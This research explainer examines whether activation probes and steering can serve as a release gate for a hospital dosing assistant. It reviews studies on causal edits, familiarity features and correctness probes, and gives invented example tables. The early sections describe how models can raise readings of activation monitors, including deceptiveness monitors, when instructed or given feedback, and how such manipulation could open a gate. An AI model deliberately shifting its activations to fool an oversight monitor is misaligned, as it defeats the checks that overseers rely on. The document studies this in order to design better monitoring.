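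About two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the similarity rose well above the level for other unrelated words. It rose less when the model was told not to think about aquariums. Promising a reward for thinking about them raised it about as much as a direct instruction did. By the final layer the similarity had fallen to its usual level, so the concept had effectively no influence on the text. A gate that read the earlier layer could therefore have detected "aquariums" while the model copied a sentence about something else. Telling the hospital's assistant about its gate in a prompt would be much like Lindsey's offer of a reward.

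In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 25 open models. They measured how far the instruction raised the average reading, in units of the reading's normal standard deviation across sentences. At each model's most responsive layer, the increase ranged from 0.74 in GPT-OSS 120B to 16.06 in GLM 4.6V, with Gemma 3 27B at 6.08.

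They also had Gemma 3 27B work on 800 problems that required factoring the derivative of a polynomial, while telling it to think about one of 30 unrelated concepts. The concept's reading rose on all but the hardest problems, where the rise could not be distinguished from zero. Accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, but the instruction did not change it at any level. The instruction could therefore have opened a gate that required the concept "bread" without changing how well the model did the mathematics.

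Kowalski and colleagues tested simple concepts, and "this patient's clearance is poor" may be harder to activate on request. The increase was largest at punctuation and words like "the", and in Gemma 3 27B it was only 1.78 standard deviations at the least affected type of word. Measuring the feature only where the assistant writes the dose should therefore help, but a doctor who adds "please think about kidney clearance" could still raise its activation there.

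#### Raising a reading through feedback

A model might also learn to raise a reading that nobody has described to it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed neurofeedback, a method in which people see a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1 that depended on the model's own activations along some direction. They then asked the models to produce activations that matched one of the labels.

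The researchers measured control as Cohen's d between the readings for the two labels. The models could shift their readings when they wrote the new sentence themselves. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. Much of the control therefore came from choosing suitable words. An assistant that writes a long explanation before its dose has many opportunities to choose such words, and a gate computed over the whole explanation will include their effect.

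In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues separated word choice from control over the activations themselves in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. After each turn, they showed models a score based on the models' activations and asked them to raise or lower it. On this scale, 100 points cover the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of ordinary sentences.

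When models wrote freely, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But each could move another model's scores by about as much, so they didn't need special access to their own activations. When the researchers fixed the sentence, only three of ten models showed any control. The gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B.

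The researchers then replaced the earlier scores with scores from six activation monitors for properties such as deceptiveness. Without writing out its reasoning first, Qwen3.5-27B could raise the monitors' scores by about one point out of 100, and none of the eight models tested could lower them as instructed. A higher score would help open a release gate, but an increase this small would rarely matter.

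These small effects are consistent with the large ones Kowalski and colleagues found. Baldelli and colleagues compared real feedback with random feedback under the same instructions, so any effect of the instructions alone cancelled out. Their results suggest that models learn little from seeing a score, while Kowalski and colleagues' results show that naming a concept can raise its reading a lot. A hospital should therefore worry more about requests in its prompts and from its doctors than about the model learning from its score.

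Baldelli and colleagues also found that the monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. Drift that large could easily move a reading across a gate's threshold in a long conversation.

### Removing the feature

To find out whether the dose depends on a feature, the engineers have to change the feature and see whether the dose changes. Valentin and colleagues could estimate how much their landing network relied on a feature from the weights of its small prediction head, but a language model may have dozens of layers between a feature and the answer.

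The simplest change is removal. If h is an activation and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · d) d

In the invented model, (2, −1, 3, 0) becomes (−0.16, −1, 0.12, 0), and the clearance reading falls from 3.6 to 0. The engineers make this edit at every token, because later layers could otherwise get the information from the patient's file. Then they have the assistant write its doses and compare them with the doses it writes without the edit.

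Any edit can do some damage, so the test is repeated with random directions. The activations should vary about as much along these directions as along the feature, because a direction along which they hardly vary is a weak control. Removing the feature is evidence that the assistant uses it if this makes many more doses wrong than the controls do, and if the new errors are mostly doses that are too high, as expected when the assistant has no sign of poor clearance. If the new errors are too high and too low equally often, or the answers become nonsense, the edit has probably just damaged the model.

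A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces the removal test to work by Elazar and colleagues in 2021. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how a simplified version of the test misleads. For example, an activation (y, y) stores the same fact twice, and a probe may read the first copy while the model uses the second. Removing the first copy then breaks the probe but doesn't change the answer, even though the model needs the fact.

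Jiang tested small networks on tasks such as parity, which asks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Removing the single direction that a probe had found lowered accuracy on parity by at most about 5%. But a new probe trained on the edited activations was as accurate as the old one. In one network, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the edit and 98.8% after.

So Jiang repeatedly trained a new probe and removed the direction it found. On parity, removing 256 directions this way made the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lose 71% and 89% of their accuracy above guessing, while removing 256 random directions made them lose 2.4% and 1.3%. The models had depended on the information all along. In most of the runs on pretrained models, probes could still recover some of it after 256 removals, so removing all of it might have lowered accuracy further.

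Jiang also found one clear case in which a network did not use the information that probes had detected. In one training run of a small Mamba network, new probes at that layer did no better than guessing after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task.

Jiang concludes that removing one direction can't show whether a model needs a piece of information. The hospital's question is a little narrower because its gate reads one particular feature. If removing that feature doesn't change the dose, the dose doesn't depend on what the gate reads, even if the assistant uses another copy of the same information. The new probe then helps the engineers decide whether to look for that copy or give up on the gate.

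Researchers should also run the test at several layers. On a task about nested brackets, probes on Pythia-160M's activations were most accurate at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points.

### Swapping in the value from a matched case

Removal predicts only that the answers will get worse in a certain way. A swap predicts a particular answer. The engineers write two versions of a patient's notes that are identical except for the kidney clearance, which is 25 ml a minute in one and 110 in the other. They run both and put the second patient's clearance reading into the first patient's activations:

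h′ = h₁ − (h₁ · d) d + (h₂ · d) d

If the second reading is 1.0, the invented model's activation becomes (0.44, −1, 0.92, 0). The dose should now be the one the assistant gave the second patient, while the drug name and interaction warning stay the same.

Interchange intervention accuracy, a standard measure for this test, is the share of swaps across many pairs that produce the predicted answer. For comparison, the engineers swap readings along random directions. They also swap the clearance reading between patients with equal clearance, which should not change the dose. They can also try a drug that the liver clears. If its dose changes too, the feature may represent something like "be cautious" instead of "this patient's clearance is poor".

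The matched notes must lead to different doses, or a successful swap will look the same as a useless one. A swap can also work when the model answers wrongly on its own. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used matched questions that ask whether A causes B or B causes A, and found models that represent the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers. The swap must therefore start from the answers the assistant actually gives, rather than the ones a pharmacist would want.

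### Strengthening the feature

The engineers can also add to the feature:

h′ = h + α d

Here α sets the size of the push. If the assistant uses the feature, strengthening it for a patient with healthy kidneys should lower the recommended dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. Within limits, a stronger push should lower it more. Random pushes of the same length should have no consistent effect.

Strengthening, often called steering, is the easiest of the three tests to misread. A strong push along almost any meaningful direction changes what a model writes about. The assistant might start to mention the kidneys in every sentence, adopt the tone of a renal specialist and still recommend 100 mg. That would show that the feature influences vocabulary, but not that it influences the dose. The engineers should therefore compare the recommended doses and ignore the prose. If steering fails to improve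 the answers, as in Ma and colleagues' check, the result isn't decisive either, because the push may have damaged the model or been the wrong size.

Basu and colleagues' triage study shows why the random control matters. They edited medical concepts in Steerling-8B, a model that routes its processing through 33,732 named concepts. On the cases written for the study, their best setting for the hazard concepts turned them off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model uses them to spot hazards. That setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards and spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29.

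They also trained an SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B, found 3,695 features associated with hazards and fixed the top 20 at their average level in hazards the model had detected. This changed none of the 144 hazard verdicts, even at twice that level. But random features had no effect either, and the SAE was unusual, with 1,455 features active at a typical token. The edit may have been too weak, so the result is little evidence either way on whether the model uses those features.

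A direction taken from the difference between detected and missed hazards did better. At high strength, it corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections. So some of the information could influence the answer, but about three-quarters of the misses remained.

### Edits that leave the model's normal range

A drawback of all three tests is that an edited activation may be unlike any the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each number is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues also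 tested three common editing methods on real networks, and all three pushed activations away from their natural distribution.

This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a serious problem if the edit activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The dose may then change as predicted even though the model never uses the feature that way on its own. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is in practice.

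The engineers can reduce the risk by keeping edits small and by using values from real patients, which favours swaps over strong pushes. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The engineers can also measure how far an edited activation is from normal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' outputs, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

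D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

In this formula, a is the edited activation, μ is the mean of normal activations, and Σ describes how their components vary together. The library flags edits with a D above 2 by default. But D also grows with the number of dimensions for normal activations, so the hospital should measure D on unedited activations before choosing its own limit.

### "Located but Not Releasable"

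In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (August 2026) followed one piece of unused information through nearly all of these steps in a tiny model, with 25.7 million parameters, whose task was to tell cause from correlation. Each test problem, or "world", gave observations of two quantities, X and Y, and asked what would happen to Y if someone set X to a certain value.

In some worlds the correlation and the causal effect had opposite signs, as when a good drug looks harmful because doctors give it to the sickest patients. In new worlds of this kind, the model's answers followed the correlation, although Xun had found in earlier work that probes could read the causal structure from its activations. Xun fixed the pass marks and the wording of each possible conclusion before collecting the relevant data.

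#### What 11 of 50 means

Xun measured behaviour by the slope Δ, the change in the model's numerical answer when X rises by one. An intervention's release rate is

R = (Δ(edited) − Δ(normal)) / (Δ(blanked) − Δ(normal))

where "blanked" means that Xun had zeroed the observational evidence. An R of 1 means the intervention reproduces the whole shift that blanking causes. If blanking shifts the slope by less than 0.05, the denominator is too small to use and Xun excludes the world.

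The plan required measurable coupling between the activations and behaviour in at least 25 of 50 worlds, but Xun found it in 11. In the other 39, the shift was too small to measure, so those worlds provide no evidence that the causal structure affected the answer, though the model may still have used the structure in some of them. In the 11 measurable worlds, edits at the tokens that held the evidence had release rates of about 0.8, compared with 0.19 to 0.33 at other tokens.

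The decoder, a small nonlinear probe, separated the types of world with an AUROC of 0.962, but this fell to 0.658, 0.640 and 0.366 (worse than guessing) when Xun held out whole families of worlds. On CLadder, a separate set of questions about causes, the AUROC was between 0.022 and 0.292, so the probe ranked most pairs of cases in the wrong order. A gate built on this probe would have done very well in its first tests and then favoured the wrong cases.

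#### Finding the place and failing to use it

Xun then looked for where the information could affect behaviour. Of 608 worlds, 48 met the conditions for this test. Xun copied in activations from a matched version of each world in which the model behaved as wanted. At the best location, this restored 89% of the shift on average. The later layers could therefore use suitable activations at that point, but the test required a matched version of the world, which isn't available in normal use.

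The next step was a system to detect when the model needed help and edit its activations automatically. In calibration, the detector raised no false alarms on ordinary worlds. In the final test, it fired on 6.9% to 7.3% of the answers in ordinary worlds, where no edit was needed, and on none of the 2,400 answers in the worlds it was meant for. In those worlds, the system therefore behaved exactly like the unedited model. Xun at first took this to mean that the edits didn't work, and only the record of individual answers showed that none had been made there. A hospital should likewise count how often its gate opens for each kind of patient, because an overall average can hide the fact that it never opens for the patients it was meant for.

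Finally, Xun removed the detector and steered every answer. The model's constant pull towards the correlation fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, still far above the target of 0.08. Steering also made the model's answers less responsive to the true causal effect. The slope relating the two should be 1, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Computing a separate direction for each world barely helped.

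Xun tested one small model on an artificial task and tried only linear edits at one location, so the numbers won't carry over to a hospital's assistant. The study still shows that a model's ordinary answers can fail to reflect information that probes can read, even when researchers can find where that information would matter.

### The dosing assistant

The hospital's engineers run the tests on two candidate assistants, each of which gets 80% of doses right. They use 1,000 patients with poor clearance for the removal test, and matched pairs or patients with healthy kidneys for the others. All the figures are invented:

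| Edit | Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doses right | 80% | 80% |
| Remove clearance feature | Doses right | 79% | 50% |
| Remove comparable random direction | Doses right | 79% | 79% |
| Swap clearance reading | Dose changes as predicted | 3% | 72% |
| Swap along random direction | Dose changes as predicted | 2% | 2% |
| Strengthen clearance feature | Dose goes down | 4% | 65% |
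| Strengthen random direction | Dose goes down | 3% | 4% |

Assistant A hardly uses the feature. Removing it lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the same as removing a random direction. The engineers also check the individual doses, because a stable average could hide many changes that cancel out. The removal makes 12 right doses wrong and 2 wrong doses right, so it has little effect. Strengthening the feature makes assistant A mention the kidneys in 90% of its explanations instead of 40%, but the doses stay almost the same. If the engineers had judged the steering by the explanations, they would have wrongly concluded that the feature affects the doses.

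The gate on assistant A therefore checks a concept that the dose barely depends on. Its readings might still correlate with correct answers, but not for the reason the engineers expected, which was that the assistant would base its doses on the concept. They train a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe can still distinguish poor clearance from normal, they look for another copy of the information that the assistant does use, including in earlier layers. If it can't, and the result is the same at every layer they try, the assistant may be choosing doses from something like a memorised table, and a clearance gate is the wrong check for it.

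Assistant B clearly depends on the feature. Removing it introduces errors in 315 correct doses and corrects 15 wrong ones. Of the new errors, 290 are overdoses, as expected if the assistant now treats the patients' kidneys as healthy. But 20% of assistant B's doses are wrong even with the feature intact, and the feature may be just as active and influential when assistant B lowers a dose by the wrong amount.

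## Testing whether activation predicts correct answers

The gate can catch assistant B's errors only if its readings are usually lower for wrong doses than for right ones. Researchers have often looked for such a signal inside language models. They most easily find a signal of familiarity, which indicates that a name or topic appeared in the model's training data, whether or not the model can give correct facts about it.

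### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the names in between. Each feature then got a score:

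separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They computed this for each type of name and picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the types, so it had to work for films as well as cities. They found an unknown-name feature by reversing the subtraction. In the 2B model, "Michael Jordan" activates the known-name feature, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-name feature.

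Both features affect whether the model answers. When the team strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the 2B model, the model refused almost every question about unknown names. The added vector was about twice as long as a normal activation, which is large enough to cause side effects. But the team also removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, which doesn't require adding a vector, and refusals dropped sharply. The model also refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the team strengthened the known-name feature.

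Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for recognised names suppress that refusal. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* recounts an experiment with another made-up person, Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer until the researchers added an internal signal of familiarity, and then it produced plausible false details. Such false answers can probably also occur without intervention. As ht0324 notes in a review of Anthropic's paper, the name of someone like the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't have the answer.

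The "known answer" signal allows the model to attempt an answer but doesn't supply one. A gate that required the signal would open whenever the signal had wrongly suppressed a refusal. A model can also make the opposite error and avoid a question it could answer. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an "I don't know" feature became more active when a prompt cast a model as a preschool student. The model then avoided a question about the square root of 27 that it answered correctly without the prompt.

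How Ferrando's team labelled names also limits what the known-name feature can mean, since a model that gets two facts about a film right can still get the third wrong. The team dropped names the model knew only a little about, which are probably the hardest cases for a gate.

### Famous athletes and invented achievements

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and reliability on the same names. The July 2026 study tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The names came in four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), each with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names. The models had to say in one sentence who or what each name referred to.

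Brzezinka read the activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. The idea was that a known name would produce strong activity in a few neurons, while an unknown one would leave the activity spread over many. For activations a₁, a₂ and so on in one layer, each neuron's share is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

and the sum p₁² + p₂² + … measures how concentrated the activity is. Take an imaginary layer with four neurons. If their activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, one neuron has a share of 0.75 and the sum is 0.58. If all four are equal, it is 0.25. A related measure uses the entropy of the shares. Neither measure needs labelled examples.

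The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every group and model size. A trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Invented names can look odd, so Brzezinka also compared famous athletes with real but obscure ones, and the AUROC was still 0.97 to 1.00.

Each model then described every athlete five times, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about the famous athletes. A model's answers about an athlete counted as fully correct only if all five passed.

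| Model | Familiarity AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The models often identified the right person but added something false, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict grading is a little too harsh, since it also failed some answers that a length limit had cut short. The lenient grading did not penalise those cuts or minor omissions. The pattern is the same under both. A gate that recognised famous athletes perfectly would release the smallest model's answers about all 42 of them, but that model is reliable on only six, even under the lenient grading.

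Brzezinka tested whether activations could separate the famous athletes a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong. Where both groups had at least eight athletes, the trained probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models and grading thresholds. The two familiarity measures reached 0.68 to 0.78 at best. Brzezinka tried every layer and kept the best one, which inflates these scores. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 athletes and repeated the search, the best layer still exceeded about 0.70 to 0.74 in 5% of runs. With only 42 athletes, chance could easily produce even higher scores. The 0.93 comes from the largest model and rests on nine athletes that the model described unreliably, so Brzezinka treats it as suggestive.

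The study also tried semantic entropy, which measures how much several answers to one question differ in meaning. For picking out the fully correct athletes it had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models, and Brzezinka concludes that it succeeds where the familiarity measures fail. But that comparison included the 84 obscure and invented athletes. If they all count as wrong, a detector that could only tell who was famous would do very well on it. In the largest model, it would rank the 19 fully correct athletes above those 84 and tie them with the 23 other famous ones:

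(84 + ½ · 23) / 107 = 0.89

This is higher than the 0.87 for semantic entropy, so these scores don't show that semantic entropy can detect errors about famous people. Testing a gate on a mixture of easy and impossible questions can mislead in the same way.

The Bielik models made almost no use of their familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they refused twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for one sentence, which may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B received the same prompts and refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes.

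Telling famous people from invented ones is easy, so the flat familiarity scores don't show that small models recognise names as well as large ones do. Brzezinka measured reliability only for athletes, and Claude models did all the grading. Gemma-4 showed the same split between familiarity and reliability, so the result is probably not specific to Bielik.

The hospital still has good reason to block when a drug's name is unfamiliar to the assistant, because a pharmacist should then choose the dose. But common blood thinners are as familiar to the assistant as Lewandowski is to Bielik, so an interaction feature that mostly tracks familiarity will be active for nearly all of them.

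### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

A more direct approach is to train a probe on correctness itself. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and averaged the activations separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong. The direction from the wrong average to the right one is the probe:

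w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

A new question's score is the projection of its activations onto w, measured from the midpoint of the two averages. The team trained the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it unchanged on other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about the model's internal state. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

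| Test questions | Direction in activations | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier predicted correct answers better than the activations did for five of the six models. On most of the other sets, the activations were clearly better, so they contain information about the model's own ability that the wording of a question doesn't reveal. A team that tested only on TriviaQA, the kind of question it trained on, would have concluded that the activations add nothing.

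The direction even worked on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, but it performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. Adding more trivia questions didn't help. This matters for the hospital because working out a dose from a patient's clearance, a second drug and a dosing rule is more like a word problem than a question about where a city is.

Part of the signal may again be familiarity. In one model, the highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One high-scoring wrong answer gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. A slightly wrong dose for a very common drug might score high for the same reason.

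*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) applied a stricter test to smaller models. Tests of this kind often mix easy old questions with questions about events after the model's training, so a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei wrote 784 questions that also cover obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar in 1968. Each probe was compared with the best of four classifiers that used only the question and, in some cases, its subject area and expected difficulty.

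For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved the prediction of correct answers by 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. On the obscure questions alone, they made prediction 2.5 points worse. The results varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so gains this small are weak evidence that the activations help. The gain was larger, at 7.4 points, for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer.

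On balanced samples from two public question sets, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's gain remained after Kazei left out the refusals, and most of it carried over between the question sets. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

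### Whether a model has to represent correctness

Kazei argues that the result for Qwen is weak because a model can produce an answer without representing whether that answer is correct, which depends on the world as well as the answer. A refusal, by contrast, is the model's own behavior, so the model's activations must contain whatever leads to the refusal.

The argument is right about correctness in the strict sense. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists lower the recommended dose of a drug from 50 mg to 40 mg overnight. The next morning the assistant gets the same question as the day before, computes the same activations and writes 50 mg again. That answer is now wrong, but no one could detect the change by reading the activations.

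A probe could still be useful, because a model can represent things that usually go with right answers, such as how well it knows a topic or how clearly one answer beats the alternatives. Llama 3.2 3B evidently has some strong signal of this kind. Kazei suspects that training created it, because Meta taught the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly. An internal sign of such questions would help a model learn to refuse them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training stage, but these families differ from Llama 3 in many other ways, so the explanation remains a guess.

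Kazei's steering experiments are consistent with this. Steering Qwen strongly enough along its refusal direction made nearly every answer open like a refusal, but only about a third became actual refusals. Steering along the correctness direction had no consistent effect. This difference makes sense because a model can always begin a refusal, but steering can't supply a fact the model never learned.

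A correctness probe depends on a correlation between the model's internal state and the facts, and that correlation is weakest where the model has learned something false. If the training data repeated an outdated dosing table many times, the model would recognize the drug and confidently give the old dose, and a confidence probe would read high.

Kazei measured the activations before the first word of the answer. Other researchers have found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in the answer tokens, where the hospital's gate measures activation. The weak result for Qwen may not hold there, so the hospital has to run its own test on those tokens.

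### Two answers to the same question

A probe may score well across many questions only because it separates hard questions from easy ones. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the attempts could give every attempt at a task the same risk of failure, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

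Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though the predictor doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones within either task.

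In general, with w as the share of pairs that come from the same task,

pooled AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC between tasks)

In the example, w is 0.18. In the researchers' main benchmarks it was below 0.1%, so the usual score is almost no help in comparing attempts at the same task. On 80,000 recorded attempts by Llama models at coding tasks, a predictor that used each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but its AUROC within tasks was 0.5 because it gave every attempt at a task the same score. A predictor that used the first five steps of each attempt had an AUROC of 0.69 pooled and 0.54 within tasks. Probes on the agents' activations were also weak early in an attempt.

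*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made this comparison for a model's reasoning. The study first appeared in July 2026, and a November version added the most informative tests. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. He gave it logic puzzles and trained a probe on the activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only attempts that hadn't stated an answer by that point.

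This restriction corrected a mistake in earlier versions, where the probe had read everything before the line with the final answer. Kirin found that 56% of those answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. This matters for a claim that the model's state predicts success in advance, though it wouldn't matter much for a release gate, which may inspect a finished draft.

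In a first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own words. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added simple facts about each puzzle to the comparison, such as its length and number of proof steps. On these puzzles, the facts and word probabilities together reached 0.681, nearly the same as the activations alone, at 0.683. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the uncertainty interval for the improvement included zero.

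Difficulty can't explain why one attempt at a puzzle succeeds and another attempt at the same puzzle fails. Kirin found 73 such pairs of attempts in the held-out puzzles. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of them, with an uncertainty range of 64% to 83%, so it detected something about the particular attempt.

A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did just as well as the probe, at 75%. Both may have been detecting how early an attempt settled on its answer. In a larger collection of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt usually settled sooner. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. It ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on a sister model, neither clearly better than guessing.

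A release gate doesn't strictly need to pass this test. If it blocks answers to hard questions and releases answers to easy ones, the released answers will be right more often. But the patient's file may already show which questions are hard, and a rule that sends questions about certain drugs and patients with very weak kidneys to a pharmacist costs less than a gate and is easier to check. The hospital needs the comparison within a question if it claims that the features show whether the assistant handled this patient properly, or if it wants to use the gate to pick the best of several drafts.

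### What correctness probes can guide

Some probes improve decisions. When Kirin used a probe to choose which 30% of questions to leave unanswered, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 percentage points. The probe worked better than simple measures such as answer length. But when several attempts at a question were already finished, an early probe added nothing measurable to a count of how many agreed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work in which probes saved a good deal of computation by stopping failing agents early. In their own simulations, early stopping was worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, while existing early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

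A fairly good probe can still miss the errors that matter most. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics. Their correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work. They had decided beforehand that an advantage under 0.05 wouldn't count as evidence that the activations added anything, and the probe's advantage was smaller than that.

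They also sorted the wrong solutions by how the model had gone wrong. They let the model continue up to 16 times from many points in each solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In some solutions it could have recovered at every point tested, while in others a single step ended nearly all chance of success. For the larger model, the probe rated 47% of the recoverable solutions and 81% of those ruined by a single step as at least 50% likely to be correct, although all of them were wrong.

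This pattern is bad for a gate. If the assistant misreads the units of a blood test and then calculates consistently from the wrong number, every later step may look orderly. The solution would probably pass the gate, and asking the assistant to continue or check its work from there would seldom help.

Detecting an error is also easier than fixing it. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (*What Am I Missing?*, 2026) used a probe to decide when a model should stop and ask a question about its own reasoning, which another copy of the same model usually answered. The probe's predictions were reasonably accurate, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between the predicted and actual rates of success) ranging from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. But the interruptions made right solutions wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones. The hospital's plan to send blocked answers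 to a pharmacist avoids this problem because the pharmacist has knowledge that the assistant lacks.

### Testing the dosing gate

The hospital's engineers now test assistant B, using new features that they chose with notes from all four combinations of concept and wording. They take 1,000 patients, let the assistant draft eight doses for each, and have pharmacists mark all 8,000. Again 80% are right. Before looking at the features' readings, they build the simplest competing predictors they can think of. They also decide that the features must raise the AUROC by at least 0.05 over the best combination of these. All the figures are invented:

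| Predictor of a right dose | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, same patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the assistant gave its dose | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Difficulty: drug, clearance and number of medicines | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on the notes and the explanation | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| These three combined | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| The two concept features | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Everything combined | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The concept features add only 0.01 to the simpler predictors, well short of the 0.05 the engineers asked for, although their score of 0.77 would look like a success on its own. When used to compare two doses for the same patient, they are barely better than guessing. They seem to be more active for patients who are easy to dose, and those patients can already be identified from their files.

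The engineers split the data by patient, so that no patient appears in both training and testing. Otherwise a classifier could learn which patients the assistant gets wrong. They also repeat the whole selection of features and layers with shuffled labels, as Brzezinka did, to see how high a score chance alone can produce. Finally, they compare the eight doses, since a dose that appears seven times out of eight may be a safer choice than one that only has high readings.

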